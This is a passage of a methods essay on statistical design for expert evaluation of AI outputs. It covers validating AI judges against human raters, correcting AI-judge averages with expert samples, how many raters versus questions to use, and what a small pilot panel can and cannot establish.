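4. They subtract an allowance from the specialist's figure because AI judges are cheaper, and test whether the AI judge's figure is significantly higher than what remains. Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 0.2 for experts.
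5. They repeat this for the second and third specialists and adjust the results for having run three tests.
6. The AI judge passes if it wins against at least half the specialists, which here means two of the three.

For scores from 1 to 5, the researchers would measure the distance from the other specialists' scores instead of counting matches.

Suppose the AI judge does better than the first specialist on 5 answers, worse on 7 and equally well on 38. The AI judge then does at least as well as the specialist on 86% of answers, and the specialist does at least as well as the AI judge on 90%. The 20-point allowance lowers the specialist's figure to 70%, and the AI judge's 86% is significantly higher than that, with a p-value of about 0.01. If the comparisons with the other two specialists give the same result, the AI judge passes even though it did slightly worse than every specialist. A pass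 therefore means that the AI judge is good enough for its price, and researchers have to justify the allowance.

Calderon and colleagues proved that the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority's mark, or the raters' mean if they use scores. This target is sensible when raters disagree because of lapses in attention. It is less suitable when the minority is right, because a judge that repeats the majority's mistake scores higher than the specialist who avoided it. An AI judge that shared the strict Thai examiner's view would have scored worse on those three essays.

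With three specialists and pass-or-fail marks, the test also gives no information about answers on which the two remaining specialists disagree, because the AI judge and the excluded specialist each match exactly one of them and therefore always tie.

Across ten datasets, AI models from 2024 often passed, but the result depended on the criterion. When they judged replies to queer young people asking for support, all six models passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine criteria. Passing on one criterion is therefore little reason to trust an AI judge on another. Calderon and colleagues also warn that an AI judge can pass simply because the human raters were weak, so researchers should report how well the humans agreed.

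The original test doesn't suit studies in which different raters score different items, but the version in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does. It repeatedly draws three human marks for each item, replaces one with the AI's, and checks that disagreement doesn't rise by more than 10%. With a standard prompt, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set. When each judge could use the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95, though some of the increase may come from having several chances to pass.

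Omar and colleagues checked the verdicts against the truth on one set of pictures with known labels. Of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer and people make scattered mistakes. In simulations where two groups of raters held different views, an AI judge that followed the larger group usually passed.

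### Correcting AI scores with expert scores

Researchers can also use an AI judge without replacing any experts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which the AI judge scores every output and experts score a random sample. Researchers then use the difference between the two sets of scores on that sample to correct the AI judge's overall average.

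Suppose the AI in the invented study answers 2,000 questions and an AI judge gives the answers an average of 4.1 points. A specialist scores 100 of them, chosen at random, and gives an average of 3.6. The AI judge's average for the same 100 answers is 4.0, which is 0.4 points higher than the specialist's. The corrected average for all 2,000 is therefore 4.1 − 0.4, or 3.7 points. This is slightly higher than the specialist's 3.6 because the AI judge's scores suggest that the 100 answers were a little worse than the rest.

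The correction removes the AI judge's average leniency, however large it is. A poor AI judge makes the estimate less precise but not biased. The 100 answers have to be a random sample, or at least one with known chances of selection. If the researchers sent the specialist only the answers that looked suspicious and ignored this in the analysis, the correction would be wrong.

How much expert work the design saves depends on R², the share of the variation in expert scores that the AI judge's scores predict. Suppose researchers want the precision of n* expert scores and have N AI scores. The number of expert scores they need is

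n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

With 2,000 AI scores and an R² of 0.7, researchers can match the precision of 200 expert scores using 65. Adding more AI scores can never reduce the number of expert scores needed below n*(1 − R²), which here is 60. An AI judge with a correlation of 0.13 with the experts, like those in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, has an R² of 0.017 and would save only three expert scores out of 200. These figures assume that the researchers first fit a model that predicts expert scores from AI scores. Plain subtraction, as in the example, also gives an unbiased average but can be less precise.

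If the researchers plan for an R² of 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, their 65 expert scores and 2,000 AI scores give only as much precision as 106 expert scores, not the planned 200. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low R². Researchers can also have experts review a larger share of the outputs for which the AI judge predicts expert scores poorly. In Kim's examples, this reduces the number of expert reviews needed by at most about 13%, and by only about 2% when the AI judge's performance varies moderately.

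Kim's design treats one expert's score as the true score and doesn't account for unreliable experts. If the specialist in the example is half a point harsher than most colleagues, the corrected average for all 2,000 answers will be half a point too low. More AI scores would make that average more precise but wouldn't remove the error. The correction applies only to the average, so it doesn't make the AI judge's score for any single answer trustworthy.

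Neither method can correct for an expert sample that doesn't represent the experts of interest. The alternative annotator test scores an AI judge on how closely it matches whichever experts took part, and the two-stage design shifts the judge's average to theirs. The strict Thai examiner averaged 4.7 points on the 15 shared essays, and the other two each averaged 6.3. The three AI judges averaged 6.1. A two-stage study would have lowered that figure if the strict examiner had supplied the expert scores, and raised it slightly if either of the others had. Only a better sample of examiners could show which correction is closer to the profession's view.

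## More raters or more outputs

A team with money for more scoring can recruit more specialists or collect more questions. The better choice depends on which contributes more uncertainty to the result. For the comparison between the AI and the human professional, a short formula gives each contribution.

### The variance of an average difference

For each question, a specialist scores the AI's answer and the professional's answer, and the difference between the two scores is one comparison. This difference has four parts: the AI's true average lead, the specialist's leaning towards the AI or the human, the AI's particular advantage or disadvantage on that question, and a residual for everything else.

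If R raters each make this comparison for N questions, the average contains the true lead plus the averages of R leanings, N question effects and RN residuals. Because averaging n independent values divides their variance by n, the variance of the average difference is

rater variance/R + question variance/N + residual variance/(RN).

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 points for raters, 0.8 for questions and 1.0 for the residual. (The three specialists' leads of 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1 have a standard deviation of 0.4, but three numbers can easily spread that much when the true figure is 0.3.) With three raters and 50 questions, the variance is

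0.09/3 + 0.64/50 + 1.00/150 = 0.0300 + 0.0128 + 0.0067 = 0.0495,

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.22 points. Without the rater term it would be 0.14, the figure that applied when the three specialists were fixed raters.

| Raters | 50 questions | 200 questions | 1,000 questions | Unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
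| 12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Twelve specialists who each judge 50 questions give a smaller standard error (0.15) than three who each judge 1,000 (0.18), even though the twelve make only 600 comparisons and the three make 3,000.

### The floor set by few raters

Three raters can't bring the standard error below 0.3/√3, or 0.17 points, however many questions they judge, because new questions give no information about how other specialists lean. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the same formula in a different notation. It also shows that, because of this floor, enlarging the sample of raters or questions while the other stays small raises statistical power only to a limit, which can be far below 100%.

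In their own field, psychology, studies usually have the opposite shortage, with many participants but few stimuli, such as faces or words. In one area of research, studies averaged 80 participants and 12 stimuli. The same three authors had warned in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that ignoring variation among either participants or stimuli seriously biases the results. By their 2017 formula, if eight faces account for 30% of the variance, a study has at most about a 20% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, even with thousands of participants.

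AI evaluation has plenty of questions and few raters, but the arithmetic is the same. If the AI's true lead is 0.3 points, a panel of three random raters would reach significance only about 18% of the time, even with unlimited questions. For a panel of twelve, the limit is about 88%. (The 55% calculated earlier held the three specialists fixed.)

A larger panel also gives a better estimate of how much raters differ, which makes the confidence interval narrower still. With Judd and colleagues' method, the 95% interval for three raters and 50 questions extends about 2.9 standard errors to either side, or 0.65 points. With twelve raters, it extends about two standard errors, or 0.30 points, so the interval shrinks by more than half even though the standard error falls by only a third.

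Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that significant results from low-powered studies tend to exaggerate the true effect. With a standard error of 0.22, the AI's measured lead must be at least 0.44 points to be significant, and more if the researchers have to estimate the variances. If the true lead is 0.3, every significant result in the AI's favour overstates it by at least 45%.

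The formula assumes random samples, as do the limits on expert prevalence. The research methods blog Data Colada criticises earlier advice to use dozens or hundreds of stimuli because it pays little attention to how researchers choose them.

### Why 150 ratings are not 150 independent facts

Dividing the standard deviation of all 150 comparisons by √150 understates the standard error. In the example, a single comparison has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.64 + 1.00), or 1.32 points, so this calculation gives a standard error of 0.11, half the correct figure. The AI's lead would then seem to lie safely between 0.09 and 0.51 points. With 1,000 questions, the same calculation gives 0.024, while the correct figure is 0.18, about seven times as large.

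The shortcut fails because comparisons by the same rater share that rater's leaning. Statisticians call such a group of related values a cluster. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe the Moulton factor, which is the ratio of the true variance to the variance calculated as if all values were independent. For clusters of M values with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, it has the same form as the divisor in the effective number of raters:

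1 + (M − 1)ρ.

Two comparisons by the same specialist have a correlation of only 0.05 (0.09/1.73), but each specialist makes 50 comparisons, so the factor is 3.5. Two comparisons on the same question have a higher correlation, 0.37, but there are only three per question, so the factor is 1.7. A specialist's weak but consistent leaning can therefore reduce precision more than strong agreement about individual questions.

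Economists usually correct for clusters with a cluster-robust standard error. Applied to the panel, this method adds up each specialist's deviations from the overall average and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of those totals. It allows for any pattern within one specialist's scores, which makes it useful when there are many clusters. With three specialists, however, it must estimate the spread from only three totals. If the researchers use the usual multiplier of about two, they will find a significant difference in about 19% of studies where none exists, instead of 5%, even if the questions add no variance of their own.

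The researchers could restore the 5% by using the multiplier of 4.3 for three raters, but that would return them to the earlier analysis of three averages. The correction also assumes that clusters are independent, but all three specialists judge the same 50 questions. If those questions happen to suit the AI, all three totals will be too high, and the spread between them won't reflect this error.

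Another common method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data to see how much the result varies. Resampling three specialists with replacement can produce only ten different panels, and one draw in nine consists of the same specialist three times. The wild cluster bootstrap, a variant often used when there are few clusters, randomly flips the signs of each cluster's deviations. Three specialists allow only eight patterns of signs, so its minimum one-sided p-value is 0.125, the same as the sign test's. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), this variant seems to be valid only if the clusters are alike in rather restrictive ways.

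*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* recommends mixed models, which estimate the rater, question and residual variances together. These models are right for a panel if the researchers specify their design correctly in the software. Judd and colleagues have seen published studies in which everyone responded to the same items but the analysis assumed each person had different items, which hides the variation between items. But even a correct mixed model can't estimate the rater variance well from three raters.

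### Dividing a fixed amount of scoring

Suppose the researchers can afford 150 comparisons. If every rater judges every question, adding raters means using fewer questions. The variance is lowest when the rater term equals the question term, which happens when

R = √(total comparisons) × rater standard deviation/question standard deviation.

For 150 comparisons this gives 4.6 raters. With five raters and 30 questions, the standard error is 0.21, hardly better than the 0.22 with three raters and 50 questions. The choice matters more when there are more comparisons. With 600, the standard error is 0.15 for nine raters and 67 questions, compared with 0.19 for three raters and 200 questions.

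The researchers can do better by not having every rater judge every question. If k raters judge each question and T is the total number of comparisons, there are T/k questions. With the work shared equally, the variance is

rater variance/R + k × question variance/T + residual variance/T.

For a given panel and budget, k affects only the question term, so the variance is lowest when k is 1. The standard error is 0.16 if six specialists divide 150 questions among themselves and 0.22 if all six judge the same 25 questions.

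"More raters" can mean more people on the panel or more people per output, and these have different effects. Korn and Welty compare the choice to testing a restaurant, where either 1,000 people each try one meal or 20 people all try the same 50 meals. Both plans produce 1,000 ratings, but the first has more people and more meals. With the standard deviations from the invented study, the standard error would be 0.04 for the first plan and 0.14 for the second. A team that needs specialists usually can't find 1,000 of them. Its version of the first plan would have a few specialists each judge hundreds of outputs, so the rater term would stay large.

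Judd and colleagues describe a compromise for studies where each judgement takes a lot of effort. If 30 people give 15 responses each, they can all judge the same 15 items, or they can each judge a different set of 15, which requires 450 items. The compromise is to split them into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items. This requires only 45 items, and it reduces the risk of an unusual selection compared with having everyone judge the same 15.

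One rating per question gives no information about agreement between raters and little about any single answer. A sensible compromise is to have one specialist judge most of the questions and the whole panel judge a random subset.

However the work is divided, the same specialist should score both answers to a question, so that the specialist's leniency cancels out when the two scores are compared. Suppose three specialists scored only the AI's answers and three others scored only the professional's. With the leniency variance of 0.2 used earlier, differences in leniency alone would give the comparison a standard error of 0.37 points, more than the AI's measured lead.

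### Evidence from professional translators

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these choices with professional translators, who marked errors in machine translations from a 2022 competition. Fifteen systems had translated 181 documents from English to German, and 13 had translated them from English to Chinese. For each language, three translators judged every document, drawn from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese. This produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

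The team then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. It measured stability as how often a repeat study would put two systems in the same order when the original had found a significant difference between them. Studies that used one rating for each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies that used two ratings for each of n/2 documents, as the formula predicts. Rankings were also much more stable when the same translator rated all translations of a document. For German, this roughly doubled the stability compared with unrestricted assignment.

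Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item, but not one rater for all items. Their studies spread the ratings over a pool of translators, and they recommend giving each translator an equal share. All the simulated studies drew on the same six or seven translators per language, so they show how stable a ranking is within that pool, but not whether other translators would have produced the same ranking.

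### Simulations with crowd ratings

*Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita and colleagues, appears to give the opposite advice. It examines how best to split a fixed number of ratings between more items and more ratings per item. The researchers simulated two AI models and compared their answers with human ones. Model A drew its answers to each item from the same distribution as the human raters. Model B did the same with some random noise added, so a good test should show that A is better.

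The team based the simulated human answers on real data, most of it about whether comments or chatbot conversations were toxic, unsafe or offensive. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and from 1 to 500 ratings per item. They also compared several metrics. Accuracy is how often the model's most common answer to an item matches the humans' most common answer. Total variation compares all the answers, so it distinguishes a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split.

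The table gives the smallest budget at which the difference between the models was significant at the 0.05 level in the simulation, and the number of ratings per item that worked best.

| Data | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
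| Offensiveness in 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs: point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs: job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric. The smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than ten ratings per item, although accuracy usually did best with one or two.

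When ratings are combined by majority vote, rating more items is often better than collecting more ratings per item, because the vote ignores the size of the majority. Suppose 90% of specialists would pass each of one AI's answers and 60% would pass each of another's. With one specialist per answer, the expected pass rates are 90% and 60%. With a majority vote of 15 specialists per answer, they are nearly 100% and 79%, and with 101 specialists they are about 100% and 98%, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21 and then to about 2. In the simulation with toxic comments and 2,500 ratings, model A had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one rating per item, but in only 48% with 50 ratings per item.

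Total variation retains the difference between 90% and 60%, but measuring it takes many ratings per item. Accuracy can also require many ratings, as the question about job changes shows. That question had 12 possible answers, and even the most common one received only about a quarter of responses, so a single rating was a poor guide to which answer was most common.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar simulations for numerical ratings, such as toxicity on a five-point scale. Five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, a comparison of the models' average errors needed at least 25 ratings per item to reach significance. For some metrics, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item was worthwhile even though it meant rating fewer items.

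Here too, the choice between more raters and more items depended on the metric. If model A has an error of 0.10 on an item and model B has 0.12, A wins that item. If new ratings change A's error to 0.11, A still wins, so more ratings do little for a metric that counts wins, and new items help it more. An average of the errors changes with every such shift, so more ratings per item make it steadier.

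### Following raters from one item to the next

Both sets of simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, as though new people rated each one. Homan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the problem to later work. Assuming independence means dividing the rater variance in the formula by the total number of ratings instead of by the number of raters. For three specialists and 50 questions, this would give a standard error of 0.14 instead of 0.22.

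In their May 2026 follow-up, Pandita and colleagues dropped the assumption for two datasets that record who gave each rating. The DICES data suit this well because all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. The team resampled these ratings either by drawing a fresh set of raters for each conversation or by using one set for all of them. With 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 with fresh raters and 0.045 with the same raters throughout.

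Both values are below 0.05, but the assumption changed the conclusion when model B had less noise, which made the difference to detect smaller. Accuracy then reached significance at 25,000 ratings with fresh raters, but not at any budget up to 50,000 with the same raters throughout.

In the data on toxic comments, the same group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together, the smallest sufficient budget rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for the average error.

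Even these figures may be optimistic. Only five people rated each toxic comment, and the simulation produced up to 100 ratings per comment by reusing those five ratings. Pandita and colleagues call this a poor substitute for collecting ratings on a large scale.

### Applying the results to experts

The principle that raters' scores depend on each other carries over to experts because it follows from the arithmetic, but the recommended numbers probably don't carry over. Ordinary people can legitimately disagree about whether a comment is offensive, and an AI that predicts their opinions should reproduce the split. If ten pharmacists check a drug dose and two miss an error, the 8–2 split shows how easy the error is to miss, not that the dose is partly right.

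Estimating what share of a profession would accept a particular treatment plan requires many raters for that plan. A large panel is also necessary for estimating average quality over many plans, but each plan doesn't need many ratings.

The simulations also differ from an expert panel in that humans supply the answers and the AI tries to match them, whereas in a panel the AI writes long outputs and humans grade them. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method by modelling the grades each AI receives, but did not test this.

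The simulated models were also much simpler than real AI systems. Model B was a noisier copy of model A on every item, so a handful of items could reveal the difference. For job changes, a budget of 250 ratings at 240 per item covered only one tweet. A real AI may do better than a professional on tax questions and worse on inheritance questions, and no number of specialists could discover that from one question. The question variance in the formula accounts for this variation, and at 0.64 it is the main reason the invented study needs dozens of questions.

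In *Forest vs Tree*, the best number of ratings per item also depends on the goal of the analysis. In the simulation for toxic comments, total variation gave the lowest p-value with 120 ratings per item, but the narrowest confidence interval with five. Researchers who mainly want to know how large a difference is could therefore choose far fewer ratings per item. The team has not checked either recommendation by collecting new ratings.

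Finally, a number of ratings that is modest for a crowd can take experts a very long time. The comparisons of EvalAgent with its rival took 68 minutes each, so 1,000 would take over 1,100 hours. The study by Riley and colleagues is the closest in this section to an expert panel, because its raters were professionals who judged long texts, and its results favour one rating per item. A team can check whether one rating per item suits its own field by having several experts score the same small set of outputs and estimating the three variances from their scores.

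### The case for a single expert

Some developers of AI products go further and rely on one expert. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one specialist as a "benevolent dictator" over quality. This could be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. Others can offer opinions, but the specialist decides, which avoids conflicting labels and long arguments. On this view, a company that seems to need five experts to judge one conversation may have given its product too broad a purpose.

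The formula supports this advice if the company only wants its product to meet that expert's standard. The expert is then a fixed rater, so the rater term disappears and 150 comparisons by that expert give a standard error of 0.10 points. If three experts judged 50 questions each, the standard error of their average view would be 0.14 points with the same questions and 0.10 with different ones. The extra experts would add cost without making the answer more precise.

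If the company uses the same 150 comparisons to claim that specialists in general prefer its AI, the standard error becomes 0.32, slightly more than the measured lead of 0.3. Relying on a single expert also leaves the company unable to detect that expert's blind spots, which in mental health or law may harm its customers. hamel.dev accepts that large organisations or products for several cultures may need more people, and recommends measuring their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Even a small company could have a second specialist judge a few dozen outputs from time to time, which would cost little and could reveal a serious disagreement before customers notice a problem.

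## What a pilot panel is good for

*The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research* (Leon, Davis and Kraemer, 2011) defines a pilot by its purpose, which is to find out whether the methods intended for a larger study will work. Some medical teams use the word more loosely. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* reports that they call any small or single-centre study a pilot, with no clear plan for a larger one.

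Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, adapted a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials to cover pilots. In their framework, a pilot is all or part of the future study run on a smaller scale to learn whether the study can be done, whether it should be, and how. They advise against formally testing whether the treatment works, because a pilot is usually too small for that.

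By this definition, the hypothetical study with three specialists is a pilot only if the researchers use it to prepare a larger one. If they publish the AI's 0.3-point lead as their main finding, they have run a small main study, and calling it a pilot doesn't excuse its weaknesses.

### Testing the procedure

Three raters are enough to reveal most of the common problems. If half of all specialists would misread a criterion, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of three will. If only one in ten would, the chance is 27%. A single misreading shows that the wording needs work, and researchers can look for misreadings by asking each rater to explain their first few scores in writing.

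*A call for greater transparency in piloting* (Handley-Miner, Bochynska and colleagues, 2025) lists what psychologists can check in a pilot, including whether participants understood the instructions, how long the procedure took, how responses were distributed, and whether participants guessed the purpose of the study. All of these matter for expert panels too. For example, a few practice cases would show that 40 EvalAgent comparisons mean more than a week's work for each expert.

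To check blinding, the researchers can ask each specialist after the scoring which of the 100 answers came from the AI. Someone who is only guessing will get about 50 right, and will get 65 or more right less than 1% of the time. If a specialist does that well, the researchers need to find out how they recognised the AI. The researchers can remove differences in layout or stock phrases. But if the specialist recognised the AI because its answers were better or worse, the researchers can't hide that without changing what the panel is judging.

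This check works only if the pilot includes the human answers. Leon and colleagues recommend a control group in pilots of clinical trials for a similar reason, since blinded assessment may go quite differently when there is more than one group.

A pilot can also show that scores bunch at one end of the scale. If nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5, one side has little room to score higher than the other. The researchers can then describe the levels in more detail or ask for pairwise comparisons. Harder questions would also spread the scores, but the result would then apply only to harder questions. In the counselling study, a few trial sessions before the 15 experts began rating might have shown the researchers that their simulated clients were too compliant for one of the scales.

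Eldridge and colleagues want researchers to decide in advance how the pilot's results will affect the next step. Some teams use a traffic-light system, with one range of results for going ahead, another for going ahead with changes, and a third for stopping. The thresholds should be loose, because pilots also estimate practical matters imprecisely. If three of 12 invited specialists accept, the acceptance rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 53%, so recruiting another 12 could take from 23 to 135 invitations. In one pilot that Eldridge and colleagues describe, the team had hoped at least half of the family medicine groups it contacted would take part, but only 24% did. The team took this as a reason to change its plan rather than abandon it.

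### Turning a disagreement into a better rubric

The three specialists split 2–1 on 14 of the AI's 50 answers. One of these answers was about the tax on giving a house to a relative. It explained the tax correctly but didn't mention the deadline for reporting the gift. Two specialists passed it and the third rejected it.

The rubric required answers to be "accurate and complete". When the researchers asked for reasons, the first two specialists said they had taken "complete" to mean that the answer dealt with the client's question. The third had taken it to mean that the answer covered everything the client needed to do, and was the only one to reject three other answers, for the same reason.

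The researchers then reviewed the remaining ten splits. In seven, someone had missed an error and changed their mind when a colleague pointed it out. In the other three, the specialists understood each other but still disagreed about how much risk a client should take.

Only the four disagreements about completeness call for a new rule. The researchers could write that an answer fails if it contains an error, or if it omits something that would make a client who relied on it alone lose money or a legal right. Under this rule, all three specialists reject the answer about the house, because missing the deadline brings a penalty. They all pass the other three, which left out only background information.

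The seven oversights suggest that the raters need more time or shorter sessions. The three disagreements about risk should stay in the data, because a rule that forced the specialists to agree would hide a real division in the profession.

With the new rule, the number of answers that all three specialists pass rises from 30 to 33, and the number that at least two pass falls from 40 to 39. These changes are small, but they show why Leon and colleagues generally advise against merging pilot data with data from the main study, since the procedures differ slightly. The researchers also need to test the new rule on fresh answers, because the specialists have already discussed these.

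This process can introduce bias even if everyone is honest. Handley-Miner and colleagues point out that researchers who try several versions of a study tend to keep the one with the strongest effect. Suppose the AI's true lead is 0.2 points under each of three rubrics, and the researchers try each rubric on a different set of 50 questions. If each measured lead has a standard error of 0.14 points, the largest of the three will be about 0.32 points on average. The researchers should therefore choose a rubric for how well it captures what clients need, and report the versions they rejected.

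### The spread between raters

Researchers also use pilots to estimate how much raters differ, because they need that figure for the variance formula. Three raters are too few to estimate it with useful precision.

Let s be the standard deviation among n raters in the pilot and σ the true standard deviation among all specialists. If specialists' leanings follow a bell curve, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows what statisticians call a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three raters, this quantity falls between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of samples. Solving for σ gives an interval from

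s√(2/7.38) = 0.52s to s√(2/0.0506) = 6.3s.

The three specialists' leads have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the true figure could be anything from 0.21 to 2.5.

| Raters in the pilot | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Cautious planning value (80% upper limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 0.71 to 1.7 | 1.3 |
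| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 1.1 |

Planning a panel from a small pilot is less reliable than the table suggests, because the number of raters needed to reduce their part of the uncertainty to a given size depends on the square of the standard deviation. If a pilot with three raters suggests a panel of ten, the right number could be as low as three or nearly as high as 400. With twelve raters in the pilot, the range would be from five to 29. Small pilots also underestimate the standard deviation more often than not. With three raters, the estimate is below the true value 63% of the time, and less than half of it 22% of the time.

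Many medical researchers follow a rule of thumb that a pilot needs 12 participants per group. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, the rule is based on how precisely the variance can be estimated from 12 people, not on the power to detect an effect. The same arithmetic applies to the raters in a pilot panel.

The pilot gives a much better estimate of how much the AI's lead varies from question to question, because it has 50 questions. The standard deviation across questions was 1.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.25 times that estimate. A three-rater pilot can therefore help a team decide how many questions to use, but it is little help in deciding how many specialists to recruit.

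### Planning on the pilot's effect

According to NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, guidance from the US government's centre for research on complementary medicine, one of the most common misuses of a pilot is to calculate the size of the main study from the effect the pilot found. Here, that would mean using the AI's lead in the pilot to calculate how large a study would be needed to confirm it. *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* (Liu and Yamamoto, 2026) looked at 580 political science studies registered in 2024 that gave some explanation of their sample size. In 84 of them, the researchers had based their expected effect on a pilot or an earlier study.

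If we hold the three specialists fixed, the number of questions needed for 80% power is about 7.85 × (standard deviation/lead)². A lead of 0.3 points requires about 90 questions, as calculated earlier. But the interval for the lead ran from 0.02 to 0.58. A lead of 0.58 would require only about 23 questions, while a lead of 0.02 would require well over 10,000.

Leon and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. In a pilot with 18 patients per group, the treated patients do better by half a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 1.17. Detecting an effect the size of the lower limit would take 576 patients per group, and detecting one the size of the upper limit would take 12. Even that range is too narrow, because the interval includes zero and the required sample size grows without limit as the effect approaches zero.

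The errors don't cancel out over many studies either. If a pilot overstates the lead by half, the main study will have only 44% of the questions it needs. If the pilot understates the lead by half, the main study will have four times as many as it needs. Liu and Yamamoto proved that the power calculated from a pilot is biased even if the pilot's estimate of the effect is unbiased. The bias can go in either direction, and the standard statistical corrections they tried didn't remove it.

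The bias gets worse when researchers follow up only promising pilots. Suppose the AI's true lead is 0.2 points and many teams run pilots with 50 questions, each with a standard error of 0.14. They run a main study only if the pilot shows a lead of at least 0.3, which happens 24% of the time. The average lead among those pilots is 0.38 points. A team that relies on this figure will plan for 54 questions and expect 80% power, but with a true lead of 0.2 its power will be about 31%. It would have needed nearly 200 questions for 80% power. If each pilot also has different specialists, whose leanings have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error rises to 0.27 and the average lead among pilots that pass the threshold rises to 0.48.

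Albers and Lakens named this problem follow-up bias in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*. In their version, researchers use the pilot to calculate the sample size for the main study and go ahead only if they can recruit that many people. Smaller estimated effects require larger samples, so the studies that go ahead are again those whose pilots overstated the effect. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, gives an example with three groups of 25 people. A pilot of that size can easily produce an estimate that group membership explains 1% of the variation in the outcome when it really explains about 6%. Researchers would then calculate that they need 957 people instead of about 160, and many would give up.

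In *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006), Kraemer and colleagues predicted that researchers who relied on pilots in this way would most likely abandon studies worth doing and run the others with too little power. Published effects are no safer for planning. Simonsohn explains in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (2013) that journals favour significant results, which tend to overstate the true effect.

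Using a pilot's estimated effect only to decide whether to continue is risky too. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, reports simulations in which researchers ran a main trial if the pilot's estimate exceeded 0.25 standard deviations, the smallest effect that mattered. They went ahead after 19% of pilots when there was no true effect, and stopped after 19% of pilots when the true effect was 0.5 standard deviations.

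Some teams use a looser rule and continue if the smallest important effect falls within the pilot's confidence interval. Sim objects that this can reward small pilots, because collecting less data makes the interval wider and so more likely to include that effect. The invented study's interval for the AI's lead among specialists in general runs from −0.7 to 1.3 points, which includes every difference likely to matter.

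### Planning on a difference that matters

Sim's alternative starts from the fact that researchers have to estimate the standard deviation but choose the difference they want to detect. The AI's lead in the pilot is a rough guide to what a larger study might find, but it has no bearing on how large a lead must be before a client or an employer should care.

Leon and colleagues apply this to trials of treatments for depression. Suppose that changes in patients' scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression, have a standard deviation of 6 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes 64 patients per group, a difference of 2.4 points takes 100, and a difference of 1.2 points takes 393. Clinicians, and perhaps patients, have to judge which difference is worth detecting, since the pilot can't determine that.

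For the invented study, the researchers could show specialists pairs of answers whose scores differ by various amounts and ask how large the difference must be before they would advise a client to prefer one source. If the answer is 0.2 points, the study needs about 200 questions with the same three specialists. The pilot may have underestimated how much the questions vary, so the researchers can replace its standard deviation for questions, 1.0 points, with the 80% upper limit of about 1.1, which raises the number of questions to about 240.

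Applying the same caution to raters means multiplying 0.4 points by 2.1, which gives 0.84. Planning for that much disagreement would require more than four times as many specialists as planning for 0.4. If that seems like too many, the researchers can look for estimates from larger panels in the same field, or recruit in stages and recalculate the spread as scores come in. They could also accept and report a wide interval if they lack the resources for a narrower one. Lakens regards limited resources as a legitimate reason for a small sample, as long as researchers are open about what they can and can't learn from it.

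### When a pilot is enough

Researchers can take a striking result seriously even if they planned the study as a pilot. Suppose the three specialists had favoured the AI by 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 points. The 95% interval for specialists in general would run from 1.5 to 2.5 points, even after allowing for how poorly a sample of three shows how much specialists vary. If the specialists came from different places and the blinding held, such a lead would be hard to explain away. Before accepting the result, the researchers should rule out a mundane cause, such as a copying error that cut the human answers short.

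One checkable success, such as a proof that Lean accepts, can also be enough to show that an AI can do a task, however small the study is. A serious failure can justify action in the same way. Leon and colleagues say that pilots are normally too small to show whether a treatment is safe, but they make an exception for a death or repeated serious harm. If an AI recommends a lethal dose during a pilot, the team doesn't need a larger panel before fixing it.

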